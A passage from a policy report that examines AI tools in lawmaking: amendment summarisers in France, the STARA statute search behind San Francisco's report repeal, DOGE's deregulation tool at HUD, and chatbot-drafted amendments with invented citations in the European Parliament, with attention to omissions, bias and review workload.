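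The standard deviation matters more to a minister than the average, because a minister who relies on a bad summary gets no benefit from the good ones. A model whose summaries scored 19 three times out of four and 3.4 the rest of the time would also average 15.1, with a standard deviation of 6.8. The real marks were probably less extreme, but they varied more for the model than for the officials.

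Gesnouin and colleagues do not publish a list of errors or a count of omissions. They also do not say whether the drafters had the full amendment beside each summary, or whether completeness affected the mark. They did release the model's summaries for the bill's first reading in the Senate, so anyone can compare them with the amendments.

### What a good score can miss

Every summary leaves out some details, and often it should. Gesnouin and colleagues reproduce an amendment from October 2023 on the tax-free sum that employers can pay staff who cycle or share a car to work. Its legal text raises three amounts in the tax code: from 500 to 600 euros, from 200 to 300, and from 800 to 1,000. The last clause makes up the lost revenue with a tax on tobacco. A summary can usually omit this clause, because French members routinely add one like it. The constitution does not let them cut revenue without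 replacing it. But the sponsors' explanation mentions only the rise from 800 to 1,000 euros, so a summary based on it would miss two of the three changes.

An omission in a summary can change a minister's position on an amendment. Suppose an amendment reads: "Retirement homes are exempt from property tax. This applies only to homes run by non-profit bodies." A model summarises it as "Exempt retirement homes from property tax." If the country has 5,000 retirement homes, 1,000 of them non-profit, and each pays 40,000 euros a year, an official working from the summary would put the cost at 200 million euros instead of 40 million. A minister who could have accepted up to 50 million then opposes the amendment and tells the chamber that it would subsidise private chains. The sponsor may reply by reading out the second sentence, but if the debate is short, the chamber may reject a measure that the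 government would have supported.

Software often scores a summary by comparing its words with those of a reference summary that a person has written. A common family of such measures is ROUGE, which in its simplest form is:

ROUGE recall = reference words that also appear in the summary ÷ all words in the reference

Suppose the reference is "Exempt non-profit retirement homes from property tax", which has seven words. The faulty summary contains six of them, so it scores 6/7, or 0.86. An accurate paraphrase, "Homes for the elderly that make no profit would stop paying property tax", contains only three ("homes", "property" and "tax"), so it scores 3/7, or 0.43.

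*Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) shows the same problem with three imaginary speakers arguing about spending money on doughnuts. On a version of ROUGE that counts pairs of neighbouring words, a summary that left out one speaker scored 0.69, while a legitimate paraphrase scored 0.07. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare meanings, narrowed the gap but still scored the incomplete summary higher, at 0.71 to 0.62.

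The DGFiP avoided this problem by asking people to mark the summaries. But people can judge whether a summary is complete only if they also read the amendment. Someone who read only "Exempt retirement homes from property tax" couldn't tell that the amendment had a second sentence. The DGFiP's slides show two summaries of one real amendment, without indicating whether an official or the model wrote either. Both describe a means-tested tax credit of 66% for families who pay towards a relative's care. One limits it to homes for dependent elderly people, while the other uses the broader term "retirement home". A reader who has only the summaries can't tell which is right, or whether both omit a cap on the credit.

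AI models now do some of this marking. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report on language models, describes a test on summaries of 3,269 bills from the US Congress and 1,237 from California, in which another model compares each summary with a reference and marks it for accuracy, completeness, clarity, conciseness and invented content. A separate mark for completeness is an improvement, as long as it isn't reported only as part of an average. A summary with 10 out of 10 on the other four qualities and 5 on completeness still averages 9. If the reference also lacks the exception, the faulty summary may get full marks.

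In *OmitEHR*, Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) present software that looks for omissions, which they describe as the most common failure in AI summaries of patient records. They trained it on summaries that doctors wrote before language models were in wide use. It learns which sentences doctors tend to include, then flags sentences of that kind that an AI summary does not cover. It needs no reference summary, takes under 20 seconds and costs between 3 and 13 cents per summary, so checking 5,400 amendments would cost 702 dollars at most. A version for legislation would be well worth trying, though it would learn officials' habits along with their judgement. If officials rarely mention the date on which a tax break ends, the software would rarely flag its absence.

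### From the ministries to the Assemblée nationale

Little public information is available on whether ministries used LLaMandement for later budgets. Its underlying model dates from 2023, and today's models write far better summaries without special training. The French state also tested a general AI assistant between December 2025 and June 2026, with 10,000 licences for civil servants, according to *Expérimentation de l'Assistant IA dans la fonction publique* (Direction interministérielle de la transformation publique, 2026).

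Staff at the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, have developed a summarising tool in-house because of the number of amendments, according to Bonnet and Masséglia (2026), two members who reported on AI in the chamber. Members tabled 83,868 amendments for plenary debate in the first year and a half of the legislature elected in 2022, nearly twice as many as in the same period after the 2012 and 2017 elections. The number fell to 51,580 for the legislature elected in 2024, which is still a lot to read when the deadline for tabling is usually 48 hours before the debate.

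Staff received a first version of the tool in October 2025. It uses a language model to summarise the object of each amendment in one sentence, at 60 amendments a minute. The sentences go into a table that committee staff and rapporteurs (the members in charge of a bill) take to meetings with the ministries. Bonnet and Masséglia describe the first results as "correct" and since improved, without giving an error rate. It is also unclear whether the model works from the legal text, the sponsor's explanation or both. For the cycling amendment, the source used could determine whether the table shows three changes or one.

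The chamber's departments all told Bonnet and Masséglia that a qualified person would systematically reread what AI tools produce. At 60 a minute, the tool would summarise 5,400 amendments in an hour and a half. Checking every summary fully, at 20 minutes each, would take 1,800 hours, so most rereading will be much quicker. Clumsy sentences are easier to spot than missing ones when someone quickly reads only the summary. The DGFiP faced the same choice about how to use the time it saved. Gesnouin and colleagues expect officials to use their freed attention to check the output, while according to the slides, officials will get their weekends back.

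Members and their aides also make their own summaries. In a survey reported by Bonnet and Masséglia, 85% of respondents used AI tools. Of the 363 who described their uses, 53% summarised documents with AI, and ChatGPT was the most popular tool. Only about a fifth of the 2,600 people invited took part, so the true shares may be lower. Members are free to exercise their mandate as they wish, which severely limits what the IT department can prescribe (Fondation Jean-Jaurès, 2026). The chamber therefore has little power to move these users to a tool that its staff have tested.

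The Assemblée nationale's guidance for members, *Conseils pour l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle (IA)* (2026), recommends looking for an alternative to a generative tool when the user cannot assess the result. Strictly applied, this advice rules out relying on a summary of an amendment that nobody in the office has read, even though that is when a summary would save the most time.

### Omission and slant in summaries of debates

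One user told Bonnet and Masséglia that offices sometimes have to make a table of 100 to 200 amendments themselves, which is "humanly impossible" in the time available. An aide may then paste them all into a chatbot and ask for an overview. Language models do not use all parts of a long text equally, which adds a risk that the overview will neglect some amendments. The chamber's own tool probably avoids this risk if it summarises amendments one at a time.

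Cunningham and colleagues measured this effect on 50 debates in the European Parliament from 2005 and 2006, with 1,242 speeches. Five models summarised each debate in four ways from both the official English translation and the original languages, which gave 2,000 summaries. Another model extracted everything that a summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared this with the original speech using BERTScore. If a speaker was missing from the summary, the score was close to zero. Three experts checked the extractions for a sample of 30 speakers and judged 96% of them correct.

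The following scores come from entering the first, middle and last positions in a debate into the researchers' published regression equation. "In steps" means the model summarised each speech separately, combined the results by theme, and then wrote the final summary.

| Model and method | First speaker | Middle speaker | Last speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 |
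| Claude Sonnet 4, in steps | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5, all at once | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Gemma 3 (a small model), all at once | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 |

Telling the models to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change the pattern. Having Sonnet work in steps made its summaries more even, partly by covering the first speaker less well. GPT-5 had the weakest bias, and newer models may do better still. An aide can avoid most of the problem by summarising each amendment separately.

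Cunningham and colleagues also found that summaries covered speakers from left-of-centre parties more fully than others, most clearly with the Claude models. The difference was mainly in how much of a speech the summary included. This slant is hard to see because every sentence in the summary can be true. The comparison accounts for when people spoke, but not for the length or subject of their speeches, so party may not explain the whole gap. The researchers also gave speakers who were left out of a summary a perfect score for accuracy, because the summary attributed nothing false to them. This makes it harder to tell whether the models misrepresented some parties more than others.

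Gesnouin and colleagues tested LLaMandement for political bias less directly, by having it continue English sentences about political ideologies and counting hurtful language, which appeared in 0.59% of responses on right-wing themes and 0.21% on left-wing ones. They concluded that the output was largely neutral. But the test involved neither French nor amendments, and could not have detected a model that summarised one party's proposals less completely. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) similarly criticises the wider research, most of which gives models political questionnaires designed for people instead of the tasks that parliamentary staff do.

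There is less evidence on what AI summaries of legal texts leave out. In *Aligning Language Models for Icelandic Legal Text Summarization* (2025), a legal expert reviewed AI summaries of court rulings. The summaries generally identified the subject and the decision but often left out key arguments and the statutes that influenced the outcome. Some also contained contradictory statements about the result, which a careful reader could at least notice without opening the ruling.

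### Officials leave things out too

A defender of these tools can reply that tired officials also drop conditions, and the evidence supports this. The tax drafters gave human summaries only 16.5 out of 20. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), expert-written summaries of medical research scored 8.86 out of 10 for completeness, against 8.40 for a Claude Sonnet model, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An office that cannot get through 200 amendments in time will also leave some out altogether, which is probably worse than having an imperfect summary of each.

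The comparison is less favourable to AI when an official would otherwise have read the amendment. An official who writes a summary by hand may leave out the condition on non-profit homes but remember it when the cost estimate looks too high. If a model wrote the summary and an official only skimmed it, there may be nobody in the ministry who knows the condition exists. Different officials also tend to forget different things, whereas a model that tends to drop a certain kind of condition will do so in every ministry that uses it, until someone notices and developers correct it.

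Researchers could count how often officials and the model each drop a condition when summarising an amendment. They would need perhaps 200 amendments for each, all containing a condition or exception, and a lawyer to check whether the summaries kept it. The DGFiP has published both the officials' summaries it used for training and the model's summaries of the 2024 budget amendments. The two sets cover different bills, so the researchers would have to choose amendments of similar difficulty.

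## Searching the law for rules to repeal in San Francisco and US agencies

The Italian and French tools work on texts that members have just proposed. Other tools search laws already in force for provisions that a government might repeal. Mistaken repeals can be hard to notice afterwards because the repealed duty no longer appears in the code.

### How to search a whole legal code

Few people could read all of a large legal code to answer one question. The US Code, which collects the main federal laws, has about 33 million words. In 1982 the Department of Justice tried to count the federal crimes, and after two years its lawyers could only guess that there were about 3,000. Surani, Gailmard and colleagues (2025) describe this attempt in *What Is the Law?* and present the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which they built at Stanford University for such searches.

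STARA first divides the code into passages of roughly 1,000 words. A passage of law often makes little sense by itself, so the software adds the headings above it, the definitions of its terms, the opening words of any list it belongs to and any proviso that follows. A search then has four steps.

1. Users define the category. When San Francisco's lawyers wanted a list of city commissions, they included every board, council, task force and working group, permanent or temporary. They excluded the Board of Supervisors, which is the city's legislature, and its committees. A language model helps turn such a definition into detailed instructions.
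2. A keyword filter retrieves candidates, typically several thousand passages. Users can switch the filter off, which costs more but avoids missing a passage because of its wording.
3. A language model compares each candidate with the definition, labels it as relevant or irrelevant and gives its reasons. It also extracts details that the user has asked for, such as the penalty for a crime.
4. Lawyers receive the list and decide what to do with it.

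The search for commissions covered the city's code and 15,833 resolutions, took 20 minutes and cost 86 cents in computing. Surani and colleagues estimate that a person would need 8 to 13.5 hours, would cost about $3,000 and would probably miss some commissions. Two city employees spent about two hours searching part of the code and found 21 and 30 of the 35 known commissions in that part.

### How accurate the searches are

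Surani and colleagues tested STARA on three searches for which people had already compiled lists.

| Search | Already known | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that agencies owe Congress | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
| Federal crimes | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

They estimated precision by checking 50 random results from each search. In the search for reports to Congress, 48 of 50 were right. With a sample this small, the true precision could be between about 86% and over 99%. STARA flagged 6,814 sections in that search, so there could be anywhere from under 100 to over 900 false alarms.

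Nobody has a complete list for measuring recall, so Surani and colleagues counted how many of the known items STARA found. This works well only if STARA and the earlier researchers tend to miss different things. If both searched for the word "report", both would miss a duty to "inform the committee in writing every March", and measured recall would still be 99.5%. STARA and human researchers both use keywords, and Surani and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

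STARA can also label a provision correctly but describe it wrongly or incompletely. Surani and colleagues checked a sample of federal crimes and found that STARA had extracted the prohibited behaviour, the severity of the offence and the penalty completely and correctly for 76% of them. Although the search had 98% precision, someone who relied on the extracted details without opening the law would have wrong or incomplete information about nearly a quarter of the entries.

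The human lists contain mistakes too. Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, tested STARA on 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance in the US states. The reference answers came from lawyers at the Department of Labor, who spend more than six months compiling them. STARA agreed with the lawyers on 83% of the questions. The researchers then reread the laws and found that many of STARA's apparent errors were the lawyers' mistakes. For example, the lawyers had left out five states that let unemployed people keep their benefits while starting a business. After these corrections, STARA's accuracy rose to 92%.

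The corrected figure may be slightly too high. Afane and colleagues concentrated on the questions where STARA and the lawyers disagreed, so a mistake that both made would still count as a correct answer. In Minnesota, one of the five states, the researchers treated a different programme as equivalent, but another lawyer might disagree. STARA's real errors included confusing related legal concepts and misreading exceptions, which matter a great deal in a search for rules to repeal.

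### From 528 reports to an ordinance

After the commissions, San Francisco used STARA to find every duty on city departments to write a report. The search found 528, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). The office set aside 40 for reasons such as being in the city's charter or in measures that voters had approved. Its lawyers reviewed the other 488 with the departments, proposed deleting 140 and modifying 34, and left 314 unchanged.

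The City Attorney does not give a precision or recall for this search. In the most similar search that Surani and colleagues tested, for reports to Congress, 4% of the results were false alarms. At that rate, about 21 of the 528 would be false alarms, and a lawyer would notice most of them on opening the section. A duty that STARA missed would stay in the code. The search's own errors were therefore fairly harmless.

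Deciding which reports to drop was harder. The lawyers and departments looked for reports that nobody produced any more, that could be merged with others, or that were no longer useful. Some were clearly obsolete. The bill, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Various Codes*, deletes a report due in December 2018 on naming an airport terminal, and another on zones for newspaper racks, all of which the city has removed.

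The same bill requires an audit of the city's surveillance technology at least once every five years instead of every year. This audit checks whether departments follow the surveillance policies that the supervisors have approved, so it is not obsolete. The City Attorney mentions consulting the departments that write the reports, but not the people who read them. Departments know best how much work a report takes, but they also have an interest in writing fewer.

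The supervisors had much more trouble checking the bill than the lawyers had checking the list. The bill was 362 pages long when it came before a committee in June 2026. Mission Local (2026), a local news site, reported that the board's clerk, Angela Calvillo, said the official digest left out some of the changes and that she and a colleague had struggled to work out what parts of the bill did. According to the San Francisco Public Press, Calvillo also said it was impossible to review and accurately summarise the bill in two days. Two eight-hour days would allow less than three minutes a page.

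Supervisor Myrna Melgar used Anthropic's language model, Claude, to understand the bill. She agreed with most of the changes but found some that needed a closer look, and asked if the city should still track whether women earn the same as men. On 30 June the board postponed the vote for two weeks.

The delay mattered because on 14 July the supervisors voted 11 to 0 to restore several reports, including those on sexual harassment complaints and on the number of small businesses that win city contracts, according to the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Meeting Minutes* (2026). STARA had presumably labelled these duties correctly, since they do require reports, but the supervisors disagreed with the decision to drop them.

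The supervisors also took the section on equal pay reports out of the bill. This did not save the reports, because an ordinance from 2025 had already abolished the duty to produce them. The bill dated from June 2025, and the code had changed since then. A list of provisions is accurate only for the day of the search, so somebody has to compare it with the current law again before a vote.

The amended bill passed by seven votes to four, and the board gave its final approval on 21 July. The change to the surveillance audit stayed in, over the objections of Supervisor Jackie Fielder. Melgar voted against the bill and said that getting rid of reports involved "policy decisions", Mission Local reported. The sponsor, Rafael Mandelman, had argued that many reports "end up being read by no one", and that departments which skip a pointless report are technically breaking the law. The Public Press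 puts the number of abolished reports at about 140, which matches the original proposal, although the bill had changed since then.

### Deregulation tools in US agencies

The US federal government planned a much larger and faster search. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a team set up under President Trump to cut spending and regulation, proposed using AI to analyse about 200,000 federal regulations and select around 100,000 for deletion. TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law* describes the plan, citing documents obtained by the Washington Post. DOGE wanted to eliminate half of all regulations by January 2026, the anniversary of Trump's inauguration.

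The tool made decisions on 1,083 sections of regulation at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in under two weeks. Staff had to assess its recommendations and mark where they disagreed, according to The Daily Beast. One employee told the Post that the tool had made several errors, including wrongly concluding that some passages went beyond the law they were based on. This is a single anonymous account with no error rate. A HUD spokesperson said the department did not intend to replace the judgement and expertise of its staff.

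FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* describes internal documents about SweetREX, a HUD tool that may be the same one. SweetREX recommends whether to keep, delete or partly delete each rule. Lawyers review the recommendations and agency staff make the final decision, but the instructions called elimination "the default case" and asked anyone who disagreed to enter their reasons in a spreadsheet. Objecting to a deletion therefore took more work than accepting it, which a reviewer could do by doing nothing. This encourages automation bias even in careful staff.

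HUD also had fewer people to object. Its legal office had lost 39% of its staff by June 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *DOGE* (2026), a critical account by the Revolving Door Project, an advocacy group. It is unclear whether HUD has repealed any rule because of SweetREX, and its inventory of AI uses does not list the tool.

Agencies usually publish a proposed rule and invite comments, which gives the public a chance to catch mistakes. DOGE planned to automate much of this step. It estimated in its presentation that SweetREX would cut the time needed to review more than 100,000 comments from 36 hours to 2.4. But the 36-hour figure allows just over a second per comment, which is too little time to read one. A former Department of Labor official told FedScoop that this work often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted to issue quickly.

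The Department of Transportation has begun using AI to draft new rules. At a meeting in January 2026, its general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that the department did not need perfect rules or even very good ones, only "good enough", according to notes seen by ProPublica. He wanted to go from an idea to a complete draft in 30 days and expected Gemini, Google's language model, to produce a first version in 20 minutes. In a demonstration the previous month, Gemini had produced a document that looked like a proposed rule and might well have passed a check of its format, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the regulations.

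The presenter at the demonstration said that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work and that staff would correct its errors. But the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since Trump returned to office, including more than 100 lawyers. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), a legal commentary, argues that the administration is undermining its own ambitious regulatory goals by cutting the workforce.

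Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, points out that courts can later strike down a rule if the agency did not follow the required procedures. But a court can act only if somebody sues, and by then the rule may already have done harm. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Wallach's warning against giving speed too much weight over quality.

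### Categories that carry a policy choice

Rangone and Megale describe three ways a search for laws to simplify or repeal can go wrong, and a high accuracy score would not reveal any of them.

One fault is an algorithm that counts obligations but ignores provisions that remove or restrict them, or exempt people from them. Suppose a city code says, "Restaurants must file a noise report each month." The council adds, "Restaurants without outdoor seating are exempt. To claim the exemption, a restaurant must send a floor plan once." If 900 of the city's 1,000 restaurants have no outdoor seating, the number of monthly reports falls from 1,000 to 100. But a tool that counts the word "must" would show two obligations instead of one, as if regulation had doubled. If the council then deleted the second passage to simplify the code, the count would return to one, but 900 restaurants would have to file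 monthly reports again.

This tool could score 100%, as could the one that listed duties by searching for "shall". STARA would do better with this example because it gives the model the surrounding text, but it could still overlook an exemption in a distant chapter if the duty does not refer to it.

The views of whoever develops or commissions the tool can also shape the category. HUD's instructions described the goal as eliminating provisions that might represent "potential overreach" or impose unnecessary burdens beyond what Congress had legislated. People with different views of regulation will apply those words differently. Suppose two lawyers each read 100 rules. One marks 40 as overreach, and the other marks only ten of those 40. A tool that flags the first lawyer's 40 rules is 100% accurate by that lawyer's standard but only 70% accurate by the second's, because the lawyers disagree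 about 30 rules. Better engineering cannot settle which lawyer's answers the tool should be tested against.

Sometimes the people who commission a tool do not define the categories it has to apply. In 2025 DOGE used AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs to find contracts to cancel. According to ProPublica, the instructions did not explain what counted as "core medical/benefits", and the model received only the first 10,000 characters of each contract. The engineer who built the tool acknowledged that it made errors and said that staff later corrected them. The same could easily happen in a search of the law. If nobody has defined a term, the model has to supply a meaning, and reviewers may find it hard to tell which meaning it used.

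Rangone and Megale's most serious concern is that an error could lead to the repeal of a substantive right. Their example is a provision for affirmative action, whose loss could violate the right to non-discrimination. A hypothetical code forbids employers to discriminate against disabled applicants and, in a separate rule, requires them to pay for equipment that a disabled employee needs. A tool that looks for overlaps labels the second rule redundant because both protect disabled workers. If the council then repeals that rule, employers no longer have to pay for the equipment.

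If that is the only mistake among 500 labels, the tool is 99.8% accurate. Its accuracy would be the same if the mistake concerned a newspaper rack, because the measure counts every error equally, whatever its effect on the law. Reviewers therefore need to read the provisions that protect people especially carefully, even when the tool's accuracy is high.

Rangone and Megale want people to decide whether to repeal an overlapping rule, but they do not consider human oversight a guarantee, since reviewers may rely too much on a result or fail to check how the system reached it. They see a particular risk where nobody consults the public, because the public could challenge or balance the tool's results.

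### What made checking easier or harder

San Francisco's lawyers had a short list of provisions and could check by reading whether each one really required a report. At 20 minutes each, the 528 provisions would take one person 176 hours, or less than five weeks. Deciding whether a report is still useful takes longer, but the departments could at least say whether anyone still produced it. More than a year also passed between the announcement of the bill and the final vote.

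HUD's 1,083 sections were much harder to judge, because a lawyer has to read the rule, the law behind it and often court decisions to decide whether the rule goes beyond what Congress authorised. If this takes four hours per section, the whole list would take one lawyer more than two years. At the same pace, the 100,000 regulations that DOGE wanted to delete would need over 200 lawyers for a year. The staff who reviewed the tool's recommendations had weeks or months at most before the Post's report in July 2025, and the deadline for the whole government was January 2026.

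It also mattered who defined the category and what happened by default. In San Francisco, the City Attorney's lawyers asked for a list of reporting duties, and being on the list did not imply that a duty should go. The lawyers had to choose each deletion, and elected supervisors then had to vote for it in public. At HUD, DOGE defined the category so that including a rule already implied it should go, and the specialists who knew the rules had to argue against that conclusion line by line.

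San Francisco lost some of this advantage by putting everything into one bill. A supervisor who wanted to abolish the newspaper-rack report but keep the yearly surveillance audit had to vote to abolish both or neither, unless a majority agreed to amend the bill. Calvillo told the committee that she would in future send overly complex bills back to the City Attorney to be split into "bite-sized ordinances". Supervisors could then quickly pass an ordinance covering the plainly obsolete reports and spend their time on the ordinances covering reports that people still use.

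## AI-written amendments in the European Parliament

San Francisco and the Italian Senate chose their own tools and could test them before use. In the European Parliament, members and their assistants have been drafting amendments with ordinary chatbots. These amendments reach committees in the same form as any others, so the staff who check them may not know that a language model was used.

The Parliament is the directly elected chamber of the EU's legislature. Its 720 members (MEPs) amend laws the European Commission proposes. They work in 24 official languages, so each new amendment adds work for translators as well as lawyers.

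### The events of 2026

The Parliament's first step that year concerned data security. In February it disabled built-in AI features, such as writing tools and virtual assistants, on members' work devices, according to the OECD's *European Parliament Disables AI Functions on Lawmakers' Devices Over Security Concerns* (2026). Its support team said some features were "sending data off the device", according to Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears*. Around the same time, the Parliament told COSAC that its main challenges with AI included a lack of tools suited to parliamentary work and having no formal policy, or difficulty adopting one. It reported training for staff but not for members.

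In July, several committee chairs warned that members and assistants were relying on AI to draft amendments. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, lists the signs as a surge in amendments needing translation, recognisable drafting styles, and occasional references to nonexistent laws. About 2,100 people, roughly 20% of staff, were using AI every day.

These signs differ in strength. A contested bill can also produce a surge in amendments, and a familiar style may only mean that someone used AI to polish a text. A reference to a law that does not exist is better evidence, although people sometimes mistype a law's number. The figure of 2,100 users is weak evidence of AI-written amendments, since it presumably includes staff who use AI for emails or background research.

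On 4 November the Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola, warned members against relying too much on AI in their decisions. Politico's *Metsola tells MEPs not to rely on AI when drafting laws* (Griera, 2026) reports her as saying that drafting an amendment with AI could not replace debate with a colleague. At the same event the secretary-general, Alessandro Chiocchetti, who heads the administration, described an MEP who had received wrong legal advice from an AI tool. The Parliament's lawyers needed two days to disprove it. Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA* identifies the tool as ChatGPT.

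Neither the question the MEP asked nor the answer is public. Most coverage of the July and November events is based on Politico's reporting, so the number of articles makes the evidence look broader than it is.

On 12 November the Parliament adopted a resolution on AI in EU institutions by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. According to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* (2026), the resolution calls for human oversight and opposes purely automated political decisions. The European Parliament's *The Institutional aspects of AI* (2026) shows that the constitutional affairs committee had scheduled a discussion of the draft report for April, so the resolution was not a reaction to the July complaints.

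The day after the vote, heise online's *AI floods EU institutions with requests and hallucinations* (2026) described a "flood" of amendments and questions driven by chatbots. There appear to be no published figures for how many members used AI to write them, or for how much the totals have risen. The European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, did report a 54% rise in complaints in 2025, to nearly 3,500, and said that chatbots were directing more people to the office, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. However, chatbots did not necessarily write those complaints.

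Widespread use of AI does not always bring more amendments. In the Assemblée nationale, members tabled far fewer amendments for plenary debate in the legislature elected in 2024 than in the previous one, although most of the members and aides who answered a survey used AI. The European Parliament could check whether its own total has grown by comparing the number of amendments to similar bills before and after chatbots became common, but this would not show the cause of any increase.

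### Invented references

An invented reference is a language model's citation of a law or source that does not exist. Language models write what is likely to come next in a text, and EU laws have titles and numbers in a regular format, so a model can produce a convincing citation without having found a law to cite.

Software can catch many of these in three steps.

1. It finds each citation in the amendment, as Linkoln does for the Italian Senate.
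2. It converts the citation to a standard form, with the type of act, the year and the number.
3. It looks the act up in EUR-Lex, the EU's official legal database, and checks that it contains the cited article.

A simple lookup still misses some invented citations. The EU numbers its acts in one running series each year, so a made-up number may belong to a real act on another subject. For example, if an amendment on toy safety cites act number 1,850 of a given year, and that number belongs to a decision on fishing quotas, the software won't flag the citation unless it also compares the type and title. The software can also raise false alarms over laws still under negotiation, which have no number yet, but a clerk can clear these up quickly.

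Someone also has to be responsible for the check. heise online's *EU cyber agency secretly uses AI for reports* describes a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in which 26 of 492 footnotes (about 5%) were wrong. Links can stop working for innocent reasons, but one supposed Microsoft address contained the name APT29 for a Russian hacker group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard. Christian Dietrich, one of the researchers who examined the footnotes, said, "All it would have taken was one click".

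### Real laws, wrongly used

A citation can also point to a real law that does not provide what the amendment needs. In an invented example, an MEP wants the Commission to be able to ban dangerous toys. The amendment reads, "The Commission may ban a dangerous toy under the procedure in Article 12 of the Product Act." Article 12 exists, but it only allows the Commission to publish a warning. If the amendment passes, a manufacturer could argue in court that the Commission has no valid way to impose a ban.

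A database lookup will pass this amendment because both the act and the article exist. In a more advanced check, a language model compares the amendment with the text of Article 12 to assess whether the article supports it. Today's models would probably detect that Article 12 does not mention bans.

They would have more trouble if Article 12 did allow bans but Article 30 limited them to food, or if a court had interpreted the power narrowly. The model can take such provisions and rulings into account only if someone knows they are relevant and supplies them. An Il Sole 24 Ore interview about AI in Italy's Chamber of Deputies describes a related risk, that a member may overlook recent legislation because the AI's answer was incomplete. The conclusion of such an answer can be out of date even if every law in it is real and correctly quoted.

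The advice that took two days to disprove was probably a mistake of this kind. If ChatGPT had made up a law, the lawyers could have searched for it and found within minutes that it didn't exist. To show that an interpretation is wrong, they have to work out the right one, find the provisions and judgments that support it, and explain why the other is mistaken.

### Correct citations that clash with the bill

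An amendment can cite the law accurately and still fail because it doesn't fit the rest of the bill. Suppose a bill regulates companies that hire out electric scooters. Article 2 defines an "operator" as a company with at least 50 scooters, and Article 7 requires operators to insure their riders. An MEP wants small companies to do the same and tables this addition to Article 7: "Operators with fewer than 50 scooters shall also insure their riders, as set out in Article 4 of the Insurance Act."

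The Insurance Act exists, and its Article 4 covers this type of insurance. But under Article 2, a company with fewer than 50 scooters is not an operator, so the amendment would apply to nobody. Its sponsor might announce a victory for riders and discover the mistake only after an accident.

Software can check whether a bill defines each term it uses and whether its internal references point to existing articles. The amendment passes both checks. A good language model given the whole bill might well find the contradiction, and an office that drafts with AI should ask the model to look for one.

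However, another amendment may lower the limit in Article 2 to ten scooters, and the addition to Article 7 would then work for companies with 10 to 49 scooters. Ten amendments that can each pass or fail give 1,024 possible versions of the bill. Software could test them all for broken references, but a lawyer has to judge which combinations are likely and what each would mean.

The MEP also has to decide how to repair a clash, though the lawyer can explain how the options differ. A lower limit in Article 2 would bring small companies under every rule for operators, while a new term in Article 7 would affect only insurance.

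| Fault | Automatic check that may find it | Why people may still need to look |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | Lookup of the act and article in a legal database | A clerk clears up false alarms; a lawyer is rarely necessary |
| Real law cited for something it does not say | Comparison of the amendment with the cited article by a language model | The answer may depend on other provisions, later changes or court rulings |
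| Correct citation that clashes with the bill | Check of defined terms and internal references, or a language model that reads the whole bill | Other amendments may change the answer, and each repair has a different legal effect |

Invented references attract the most attention because they are embarrassing and easy to prove. They are also the fault software handles best. A parliament that installed a citation checker and saw no more invented laws could wrongly conclude that its members' amendments had become reliable.

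### Minutes to write, days to refute

If the MEP got the legal advice from ChatGPT in five minutes and one lawyer spent two eight-hour days on it, refuting it took 192 times as long as producing it. The true ratio could be higher, since Chiocchetti mentioned more than one lawyer. He presumably chose a striking case, though, and most mistakes will take much less time to refute.

The following figures are invented to illustrate the overall load. Suppose that in one month a parliament's legal service receives 1,000 amendments that members wrote with AI. Of these, 20 contain an invented reference, 30 misuse a real law and 20 clash with the bill. Two members also submit AI-generated legal advice that the service considers wrong.

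| Task (all figures invented) | Number | Time for each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deal with invented references that software has flagged | 20 | 6 minutes | 2 |
| Read every amendment to find the other faults | 1,000 | 20 minutes | 333 |
| Explain and correct misused laws | 30 | 3 hours | 90 |
| Explain and correct clashes with the bill | 20 | 5 hours | 100 |
| Refute wrong legal advice | 2 | 16 hours | 32 |
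| Total | | | 557 |

This would occupy four lawyers full time, at 140 working hours a month each. Reading takes 60% of their time, because they do not know in advance which amendments are faulty. Invented references make up more than a quarter of the faulty amendments but take less than 1% of the time, so a perfect citation checker would barely reduce the lawyers' work.

Members' offices would need 83 hours to generate the 1,000 amendments at five minutes each. The legal service would therefore spend nearly seven hours reviewing them for every hour of drafting, even though 93% of the amendments are sound. If it can spare only two lawyers, they will have to read faster or leave some amendments unread, and some of the 50 misused laws and clashes will reach a vote.

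Translation adds to the workload. If the European Parliament received 500 extra one-page amendments, translating them all into the other 23 official languages would give translators 11,500 more pages to produce or check. Machine translation makes this faster, but somebody still has to confirm that every version of a legal text means the same thing.

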